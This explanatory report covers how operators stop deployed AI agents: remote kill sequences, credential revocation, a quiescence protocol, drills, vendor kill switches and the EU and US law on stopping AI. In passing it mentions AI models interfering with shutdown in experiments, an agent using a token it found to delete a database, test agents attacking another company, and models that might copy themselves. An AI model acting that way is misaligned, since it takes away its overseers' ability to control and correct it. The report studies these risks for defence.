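| MCP tool call | Nothing | Whether the server stopped, ignored the request or had already finished |
| MCP task | An empty acknowledgement, then the task's status on request | How the task will end, until its status is final |
| A2A task on Agno's server | The state "canceled" | Whether the work has stopped |

A dashboard that shows "cancelled" as soon as it receives any of these replies gives the operator too much confidence. It could show "cancellation requested" until the tool's server reports a final state, then list any payments, emails or other side effects that occurred in the meantime. Even a final state does not show that all activity has stopped, because the task may have started other work that can still act.

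## Terminating an agent from outside and confirming that it has stopped

Cancelling a run through an agent framework works only if the harness and the tool respond, and in Khan's tests they often didn't. Operators therefore also need a way to stop an agent from outside, through the machine, network and credentials it uses. They then have to check whether anything the agent started is still active.

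### Why a chat message is not a stop control

In February 2026, a user's messages reportedly failed to stop her OpenClaw agent from deleting her email. OpenClaw is software for running a personal agent that its owner instructs by chat.

A chat message telling an agent to stop reaches the model only as more text in the prompt. The harness may hold the message back until the current step has finished, and the model must then prioritize it over the original task. If a single tool call is deleting thousands of emails, the model can't respond until that call ends, so even a perfectly obedient model would stop too late. In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. A stop control should therefore work even if the model never reads the command or doesn't obey it.

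Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how well text can stop an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web agents harmful tasks and places a stop text in the second web page of each run. Excluding runs in which the agent refused on its own, the best of four kinds of text stopped an average of 47.1% of runs before any harmful action. The text would probably work less well in practice, because the benchmark ensures that the agent receives it. The text also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of ordinary tasks without the text and 22.0% with it.

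### The sequence of a remote stop

A remote stop has eight steps, and each of them leaves something active.

| Step | What it stops | What may still be active |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the run and its sub-agents | Nothing | The whole run, including sub-agents missing from the list |
| Authenticate the person giving the command | Nothing | The whole run |
| Send the command | Nothing until it arrives | The whole run, if the command gets lost |
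| End the process | The agent loop and the local programs that end with it | Scheduled jobs, sub-agents on other machines, requests in a queue |
| Cut the network | Further traffic from the machine | Local programs, and requests that other services have already accepted |
| Revoke credentials | New requests, if the service checks the credential | Other credentials, remembered permissions, accepted requests |
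| Block a restart | New launches on the machines covered | Copies of the agent elsewhere |
| Preserve the evidence | Nothing | Whatever the other steps missed |

The operator can identify the run by combining its trace, the list of processes on the machine, the gateway log, and the identifiers of any tasks on remote tool servers. Each source has gaps. For example, the run's trace will not include a sub-agent that started its own trace.

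The list may also be out of date before it is complete, because the agent can start another sub-agent. Zhu and Wang therefore begin a shutdown by preventing the agent from gaining new permissions. The service that issues its credentials marks the run's authority as retired and refuses to create or extend anything under it. Other services then list what remains. An operator without such a service can suspend the harness first. This stops the harness from starting more sub-agents, but existing sub-agents may still start others.

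The stop system has to authenticate the person giving the command, because anyone who can stop a company's agents can also disrupt its business. But if logging in takes two minutes, an agent that makes a tool call every 5 seconds will make 24 more calls in that time. A company could let anyone on the on-call team stop a run but require a second person to approve a restart. The stop system's credentials also have to be out of the agent's reach. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and it could have found an administrator's token the same way.

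The stop command has to travel by a channel the agent doesn't control. If the agent has administrator rights on its machine, it may be able to switch off any program that receives stop commands there. It is safer to run the receiver on the system that hosts the agent's virtual machine, or on separate hardware. The receiver should report when the command arrived and when the process ended, so that the operator can tell a lost command from a slow one.

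### Ending the process without losing the evidence

Killing only the harness may not stop the programs it started. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine it runs in stops everything inside, but not jobs on other machines.

Many servers automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so the operator should block restarts before killing the process. This is especially important with a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, where the operator must also end the run in the engine, because another program can rebuild it from its journal and continue. A restart block covers only the machines where the operator sets it, so it would not cover a copy of the agent running elsewhere. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

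The operator also has to save some evidence before the process ends, including unexported telemetry and the identifiers of remote tasks. Operating systems can usually suspend the process, which gives the operator time to copy its memory. Remote tasks keep running while it is suspended, so the harness should cancel them first if it can. If the process is deleting files, it's better to kill it at once and lose some evidence.

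Cutting the network can also prevent the harness from exporting its last spans or sending cancellations to tool servers. If the block applies only to new connections, the agent can keep using those already open. The operator should close these too, but leave a separate path for commands and evidence.

### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential can stop an agent that the operator can't reach, if the services it uses check the credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that long tasks may outlive an agent's first access token, so agents need a way to obtain new ones. An operator who revokes the access token but not the means of renewing it may therefore interrupt the agent for only a moment.

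The connection between an agent and a tool may also involve more than one credential. The agent logs in to an MCP server, which then logs in to the final service, such as a customer database. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised this second login, so developers often build their own solutions. Revoking the agent's token prevents new requests to the MCP server, but it does not necessarily affect a request that the server is already making with its own credential.

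If the agent uses an employee's credential, revoking it may also lock the employee out. South recommends that agents act with delegated permissions that identify both the agent and the person it represents. An operator could then revoke the agent's permission without affecting the employee's. Delegation between agents is harder to handle, because a sub-agent may have its own credential that remains valid after its parent's is revoked.

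Some services check a token's signature themselves without querying the issuer about whether the token is still valid, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires. Others reuse the result of an earlier check. A payment service that checked the refund agent's credential only at 5.5 seconds, when it accepted the request, would therefore still pay after the credential was revoked at 100 seconds.

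### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

An operator who loses contact with an agent can't send it a stop command. This problem can be solved by giving the agent a credential that expires unless a control service outside the agent renews it at short intervals. To stop the agent, the operator tells the service to stop renewing the credential. If the connection fails, the renewals stop automatically. The agent must not be able to renew its own credential, or it could continue indefinitely.

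Suppose each renewal makes the credential valid for *L* seconds, and the clocks of the issuer and the payment service differ by at most ε seconds. After the last renewal, the payment service will accept the credential for at most

*L* + ε

seconds. The clock error matters because a payment service whose clock is slow will consider the credential valid for too long. If the service also remembers earlier checks, the operator has to add the time for which it does so. An agent that makes *r* tool calls per second can make about *r*(*L* + ε) further calls.

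A shorter validity period limits how many more calls the agent can make, but it makes healthy agents more vulnerable to control service outages. The table assumes a clock error of 2 seconds, one tool call every 5 seconds, and a renewal after each third of the validity period. If an outage begins just before a renewal, two thirds of the period remain.

| Validity period | Longest remaining access | Further calls | Shortest outage that stops a healthy agent |
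|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 32 seconds | 6 | About 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 302 seconds | 60 | About 200 seconds |
| 1 hour | 3,602 seconds | 720 | About 40 minutes |

If hundreds of agents depend on the same control service, a long outage will stop all of them, some halfway through a task. An operator can set a short limit on how long agents may continue making payments and deletions without contact with the service, and a longer limit for reading files. A one-minute outage would then interrupt the risky actions but not everything else.

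Credential expiry has the same weakness as revocation, because it doesn't affect work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang also point out that other credentials may have been derived from the expired one. They accept expiry as evidence that access has ended only if the service has a trustworthy clock and the operator knows the maximum clock error and how long changes take to reach every service.

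### Kill switches from CrowdStrike and NVIDIA

Security companies now sell some of these steps as a product. CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can use it to stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company network. The product records each action in an audit trail.

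The announcement describes terminating an agent "where it runs", but at launch the switch stopped agents only at the gateway. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* lists termination on the endpoint, the computer on which the agent runs, as the next planned step. The difference matters for an agent that works on local files, because a gateway can block further traffic to models and tools but can't stop a command that is already deleting files on the computer. The announcement also doesn't mention revoking credentials at outside services or cancelling tasks on other companies' servers.

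TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes several competing products. Straiker's product can suspend an individual agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set limit. Automatic action saves the time a person would need to decide, but the operator then relies on the score to avoid interrupting harmless runs.

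Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. The delays in the earlier examples support this, since the person's decision took 300 of the 375 seconds. But stopping isn't always the easier part, because a faster decision would not help with a request already in another company's queue.

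NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents, adds security in the environment where they run "rather than the model or application layer". CrowdStrike (2026) later announced that it would extend its kill switch to agents inside OpenShell. Parts of this integration were still only planned, including a built-in sensor to observe processes, files and network activity, and a way to turn detected threats into limits on what an agent can access.

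NVIDIA announced an Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, who rely on NVIDIA's press release, it confines each agent to a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and separate hardware can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Using separate hardware is sensible because an agent that takes over its own machine still can't switch off the control. However, a quarantine can't recall a request that has already left the machine.

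These descriptions come largely from the makers. CrowdStrike's announcements and the press reports on them cite no independent test of the kill switch, and Blycha and colleagues cite no such test of NVIDIA's platform. Until someone publishes such tests, buyers have to test for themselves what keeps running after a stop.

### The queued message

Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which an operator completes the usual steps and is still wrong about whether an agent has stopped. In it, the agent reserves something with an outside provider and places a message in a queue. A remote worker, a program that takes jobs from the queue, will later turn the reservation into a completed action. In the refund case, the reservation could be a prepared payment.

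The operator then cancels the task and receives a success reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees the process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue accepted the message before any of this happened, so the worker can still complete the payment.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the first agent's payment, but it would also stop any legitimate jobs the worker is doing for a second agent with its own valid permission. If the operator leaves the worker running, the worker may complete the payment along with those jobs. The operator needs to know which permission authorised each job.

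The protocol that Zhu and Wang propose therefore traces all work back to a "root", the original grant of permission. In the refund run, the root might be the company's permission for the agent to handle one customer's request. The agent, its sub-agents, queued messages and derived credentials all depend on that root. The protocol aims for quiescence for one root, so the worker can keep running for the second agent.

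### How the quiescence protocol works

The shutdown begins with a permanent record that the root's permission has ended. From then on, the issuer refuses to grant, delegate or extend anything under it. However, work the agent has already started can still reach other services.

Each service that can carry out a side effect then installs a "fence", a check that runs immediately before an action and blocks it if the retired permission authorised it. Some requests may get through after the permission ends but before the service installs its fence. The service must issue a receipt for each one, so the operator knows which actions went ahead.

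Next, the services account for everything that could still act under the old permission, such as tasks, scheduled jobs and reservations. A job may continue only if a different, current permission is sufficient for it and the service explicitly authorises it again. If either of two agents' permissions is enough for a job, the worker can continue under the second when the first ends, but the job must stay the same. If the job needs both, it must stop when the first ends.

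Messages between services need to be tracked separately. One service can report that it has nothing left to send, then receive a job and send a message. Another can report that nothing has arrived just before it receives that message. Both reports are correct when made, but an operator who combines them would wrongly conclude that no work remains.

The protocol avoids this error by giving every message its own identifier. Let *T* be the set of messages sent under the retired permission before it ended. Let *S* be the messages that the senders report, and *R* those that a receiver has accepted, refused or allowed to expire. The operator can conclude that no message is still in transit only if

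*S* = *T* = *R*

The identifiers have to match one by one, because if the operator compared only totals, a duplicated message could hide a missing one. The operator also has to trace the work that resulted from each accepted message.

Finally, each service signs a report on its part, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example in the refund run |
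|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has accounted for its work and will refuse new actions under the old permission | The payment service has removed the refund from its queue and installed its fence |
| Not quiescent | Someone has found work that can still act | The refund is still waiting for approval |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The payment service doesn't answer |

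If any service reports remaining work, the verdict is "not quiescent", even if another service doesn't answer. A missing answer never counts as "quiescent", however long the wait.

### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation of the protocol on 17 cases. Five of them compare ways of stopping an action that a worker has already scheduled. In each, the worker acknowledges the cancellation and then attempts the action anyway.

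| What the operator did | Cases | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | 2 |
| Also ended the permission, but without a fence | 1 | 1 |
| Also ended the permission and installed a fence | 2 | 0 |

In every case, the worker scheduled the action before the operator intervened and attempted it after the cancellation, so the difference in outcome was due to the fence. The fence also worked both after the software had restarted and against a program that had loaded the permissions before the shutdown began.

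Other cases tested the verdicts. The protocol returned "indeterminate" when a service gave too little information or had no fence, and "not quiescent" when work or a message was still open. In one case, it allowed a job to continue under a separate, current permission. In another, two actions got in before the fence, and the protocol returned "quiescent" only after it had a receipt for each.

All 17 cases ended as specified. A second program, written separately and without access to the first program's decision code, reached the same result in every case. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the hashes so that the changes would not break the hash chains.

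These results show that the software follows its design, but they provide little evidence of how it would work with real services. The test ran locally, with a real worker process but no outside provider, and the "payments" were harmless entries in a file. Zhu and Wang also wrote the test cases and expected outcomes themselves, and they don't claim that any existing service meets the protocol's requirements.

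### What the protocol assumes

The proof that the protocol never wrongly declares an agent quiescent depends on several assumptions:

- The operator's inventory includes every service, message channel and place where the agent's work can have an effect.
- Every side effect passes a check that can refuse the retired permission.
- The services record which permission authorised each job and report truthfully on what remains.
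- Every message between services has a unique identifier and a recorded outcome.
- The records, fences and receipts survive crashes, and nobody can forge them.

The inventory is the hardest of these to guarantee. If the operator knows about a service but can't get information from it, the verdict is "indeterminate". If the operator doesn't know the service exists, the protocol may report the agent as quiescent while the service still has pending work. An employee who connects an agent to an unapproved tool could cause this error.

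Better log analysis can't make up for a service that reveals nothing. Suppose a payment company has no way to list queued refunds, refuse a retired permission or confirm a final outcome. Its customer would see the same evidence whether or not a refund was still queued. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can always use the remaining evidence to tell these situations apart.

Operators may therefore wait a long time for a positive verdict, or never get one. The protocol guarantees one eventually only if every necessary service recovers and reports, all messages reach a final state, and the remaining work is finite. If a provider goes out of business during the shutdown, the verdict could remain "indeterminate" forever.

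An operator can use parts of the protocol without adopting all of it. The operator can give each run its own permission, so that revoking it doesn't affect other agents. A gate such as Khan's SoundGate can act as the fence for tools that go through it, though a request it has already released may still be waiting at the payment company. For outside services, the operator can keep a list of the requests each run has sent and check the outcome of each one. If a service doesn't respond, the request stays on the list as unresolved.

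### Stand-down drills

An operator can find many of the gaps with a stand-down drill, in which staff stop a live agent and check whether everything it started has stopped too. The agent should use test accounts so that nobody loses money if the stop fails.

For the refund agent, the test run could include a sub-agent on another server, a payment awaiting approval and a scheduled job. Someone gives the stop command at a random moment, because the result may depend on what a tool is doing at the time. The staff record when they logged in, when the process ended and when the last side effect occurred. They should take the time of the last side effect from the email and payment services' own records, not from the dashboard.

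Suppose the staff stop the run after 100 seconds and the process ends two seconds later. The drill has to continue, and the reviewer should approve the refund as usual. If a test refund appears at 246.7 seconds, the stop failed, even though the dashboard may have shown success for more than two minutes. The staff should also wait until the longest queue delay, the longest credential validity period and the due time of the next scheduled job have all passed.

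Other drills can test whether the stop works when the usual login service is down, the connection to the agent's machine fails, or the person on call is asleep. Staff should also practise deciding whether to stop. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping the runs, and a drill that starts with the stop command would have left out that delay.

A few successful drills prove little about rare failures. If *n* independent drills all succeed, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below

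1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If an agent stops in every termination drill, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14% after 20 drills, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. Companies can automate the technical part of the drill to run it hundreds of times, but the result applies only to the situations they tested. They should repeat the drills when they update the framework, connect a new tool or change how long a credential is valid.

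### Undoing completed actions

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Zhu and Wang treat repair as a separate task that needs its own authorisation, because a correction is a new side effect and the stopped agent no longer has permission to cause any. If the refund agent paid the wrong customer, for example, someone has to decide whether to ask for the money back. The payment records alone aren't enough to decide that, and the decision may involve a contract or a conversation with the customer.

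The receipts from the shutdown list the actions that went through before the fences were in place, but the repair team also needs the earlier trace to find everything else the agent did. Some actions can't be fully reversed. For example, the company can send a correction after a false email, but the customer may already have read the original.

The team should generally wait for quiescence before correcting anything that pending work could still change. Suppose the operator stops the refund run after 100 seconds, and an employee immediately writes to the customer that no refund is coming. If the request is still in the payment service and the reviewer approves it at 245.5 seconds, the customer receives the money, which makes the correction false.

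## What deployed agents offer and what the law requires

A company that buys a finished agent depends on the vendor for most records and stop controls. It can route the agent's traffic through a gateway or revoke its credentials, but it can't add code inside the vendor's service to block the agent's actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents publish about such controls.

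### How the Index chose and coded its products

The researchers used language models to search for candidates and chose 30 products from the 95 they found. To qualify, a product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed a sign of wide influence, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and people without engineering skills had to be able to use it for general tasks. The 30 products are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. The Index leaves out agents that only write code and agents that companies use only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

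Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. Each coded a group of fields for every product, and a colleague reviewed each entry. They used documents, websites and demonstrations that were public by the end of 2025 and ran no experiments. The Index therefore shows whether a vendor describes a stop button, but not whether the button works. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks that offered cancellation, actions still took effect after a cancellation.

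The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. Developers of only four of the 30 products sent substantive comments.

### Traces and stop buttons

| What the researchers found | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the rate limit | 12 |
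| A documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| No documented way to stop, despite autonomous execution | 4 |

For many enterprise agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. These agents often start automatically when an email arrives or a database record changes, so nobody is watching a chat window for signs of trouble. If the platform doesn't show the run either, a customer may be the first to notice a problem.

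Overseers of the 12 products with little or no usage monitoring also cannot use the token count as an early signal. A notice at the rate limit comes only after a looping agent has used up its allowance.

The four products without a documented stop are Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some other enterprise platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Suppose a shop has 200 refund runs in progress and one goes wrong. Stopping all 200 may leave dozens of customers with an email about a refund that the agent never made. A supervisor who knows this will hesitate while the faulty agent keeps working.

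Users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Five of the 30 products offer a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or executing commands, and four browser agents ask before steps such as logins and payments.

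An outsider who wants an agent stopped has to find out whose it is. Only seven products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. In July 2026, Hugging Face had none of this information to identify an agent's owner.

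### Missing documentation and later changes

Staufer and colleagues write "None" only if they confirmed that a feature was absent. They write "None found" if they found no public information, so the feature may still exist. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

n8n, one of the four products without a documented stop, appears to have one. In *Cancel Running Workflow Execution via n8n API*, a thread on n8n's user forum, a user describes a stop function in the web interface and complains that the official API lacks it. A person can therefore end a run from the web interface, but a monitoring program that detects a loop has no official way to do so. The user also complains that the command for deleting an execution doesn't work on running ones and leaves no record that anyone cancelled it. The stop function may predate the Index, so the thread doesn't show that n8n has changed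 since then.

Customers may also fail to find a control that exists. In December 2025, a customer of the enterprise platform ServiceNow asked other users *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent* (2025). One reply recommended finding two jobs with particular names in the list of active jobs and ending them. It also mentioned a "Cancel" option in a menu on the workflow's card. Cancelling the workflow ends only that run, so an administrator also has to deactivate the agent's trigger, or the next event may start the agent again.

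The Index can be incomplete even for a well-documented product. Claude Code is the only one with information in all eight safety fields, but its usage monitoring entry mentions only that users can see how much of the context they have used. Anthropic's current documentation describes metrics and log events that operators can export, so either Anthropic added these later or the researchers missed them. A buyer can use the Index as a list of questions for the vendor, then test the answers in a stand-down drill.

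### Logging and stopping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these features, but only for high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The Act also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The classification depends on how a system is used, regardless of whether it is an agent. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under these rules, but the refund agent probably would not, even though it moves money.

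The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, intervene and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
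| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to suitable people, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 describes what the log should help people do, such as recognise risky situations, and mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider. A trace that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions but omits message content may or may not satisfy the article. An operator who deletes prompts after a few days would have to decide whether the prompts are part of the log.

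A deployer has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text of Article 26 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company that rents a hosted agent may control very few of its logs. If the platform shows customers only the latest log lines, as Agentverse did, the provider is mostly responsible for keeping the rest.

Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Ensuring a safe state is harder than halting the system. If the refund agent were covered by this rule, halting it between the email and the payment would end the run but leave the customer with false information. The legal scholar Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that laws with such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody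 acts in time.

Article 26 partly determines who may stop the system. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A night-shift employee who sees an alarm but has to wake a manager before stopping the system arguably lacks that authority.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a company can deploy a high-risk agent in the EU that has no stop button without breaching these articles.

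### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial services would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

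Companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

In the refund example, the large company that supplies the model would have these duties, but the shop that runs the agent would not. The supplier could suspend the shop's account, which would cut off every agent using it, but a refund already waiting for approval could still go through. The bill would guarantee a way to stop an agent at the supplier, but someone may also need to stop it at other points.

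The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could cause a dispute in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still under test. The department could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company's servers is outside one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it would help if the bill stated that the exception ends when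 an agent leaves the test environment.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the telemetry. This is stricter than accepting a "cancelled" message on a dashboard, but the department would not check whether work at other companies had stopped.

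Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the department didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page still listed the bill as in committee. A Senate bill followed in September, but as of 4 October Congress had not enacted any federal rules on stopping AI, according to Perez. California Governor Gavin Newsom has issued an order that seeks recommendations on emergency shutoffs, but recommendations alone would not require companies to build them.

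### Who may give the order

Perez uses an escalator to show that providing a stop button is not enough. Anyone may press an escalator's red stop button, without permission or expertise. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Letting anyone press the button also creates a risk of unnecessary stops, which can injure riders.

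An agent's stop control has to deal with both risks, so Perez asks who may stop which part of the system, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision, as well as what the technology allows.

The AI Kill Switch Act empowers the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue emergency orders. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Act contains no procedure for companies to check that an order is genuine. An attacker who forged one might take a widely used model offline, and the threat of a large daily fine would give the company a reason to comply before checking. The department and each company could agree on a second channel for confirming orders, much as an operator's own stop system has to authenticate the person who gives a command.

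Perez also examined how often anyone stops harmful AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents under rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, about 80% involved no stop, though the true share could be lower because incident reports may omit a quiet shutdown. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. This supports a duty to build stop controls into agents, but suggests that the duty would do less about other kinds of AI harm.

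Perez surveyed 40 governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop AI in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a duty to preserve evidence, but it sets no conditions for a restart. Other guidance, such as the joint advice on agentic AI that six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026, is voluntary.

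Several companies usually control parts of an agent, so Perez proposes a duty to maintain a stop control at each site where someone can halt it. For the refund agent, these sites could include the shop's harness, the model provider and the payment service. Authorities could also order a stop in the underlying infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. Zhu and Wang's protocol for confirming that an agent has stopped also needs every service to cooperate, but Perez would make that cooperation a legal duty.

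### The dispute over mandatory stops

Supporters of a mandatory stop argue that AI systems can already cause serious harm without a person directing each step. The sponsors of the House bill want the government to be able to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In an interview reproduced by his office, Lieu pointed to unauthorised hacks by advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

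A developer can stop its own model without a law requiring it. OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, but its responders took hours to begin stopping the runs. A legal duty could make companies prepare for such a shutdown, though the House bill doesn't set a time limit or require drills.

Critics worry that a stop will disrupt services that people depend on. In June 2026, for example, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 wasn't available worldwide again until 1 July. An agent that relied on either model would have lost it at once, possibly halfway through a task.

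The supporters' best reply is that companies should build controls that can suspend one account or capability and leave the rest running. The House bill requires companies to be able to suspend single accounts, and it directs the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. These measures would reduce the disruption but not eliminate it. A hospital's scheduling agent that switches to an older model mid-task may handle the rest of the task differently, so the hospital would need to test the backup in advance.

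A government could also misuse the switch, for example to punish a company it dislikes. In June, the government cited national security and a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, but it disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

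This episode can also be used to argue for legislation, because the government managed to stop the models without a law on AI shutdowns. A statute that defined incidents, required proportionality and provided for court review would give a company firmer grounds to object. The House bill does all three, but its safeguards are weak in the first days after an order. The order takes effect before any review, the department reviews its own decision first, and if it doesn't respond, that counts as a refusal. An independent review within a day or two would make misuse harder without delaying an urgent stop.

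The switch may also fail to reach every copy. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the possibility that a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself across the internet. A more ordinary problem is that some developers publish their models' weights and then have no technical means of stopping copies that others run. The House bill mainly targets hosted services, and Lieu's argument for passing it this year was about closed-weight models, whose weights are not published.

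A stop that misses some copies can still help if most of the harmful activity depends on the hosted model. For copies elsewhere, Perez's proposed authority over infrastructure could let officials order a data centre to cut off the machines that run them. Officials would first have to find those machines, and some may be in countries where the order has no force. Perez therefore also recommends preparing for a failed stop, with redundant controls and fallback systems that don't depend on AI.
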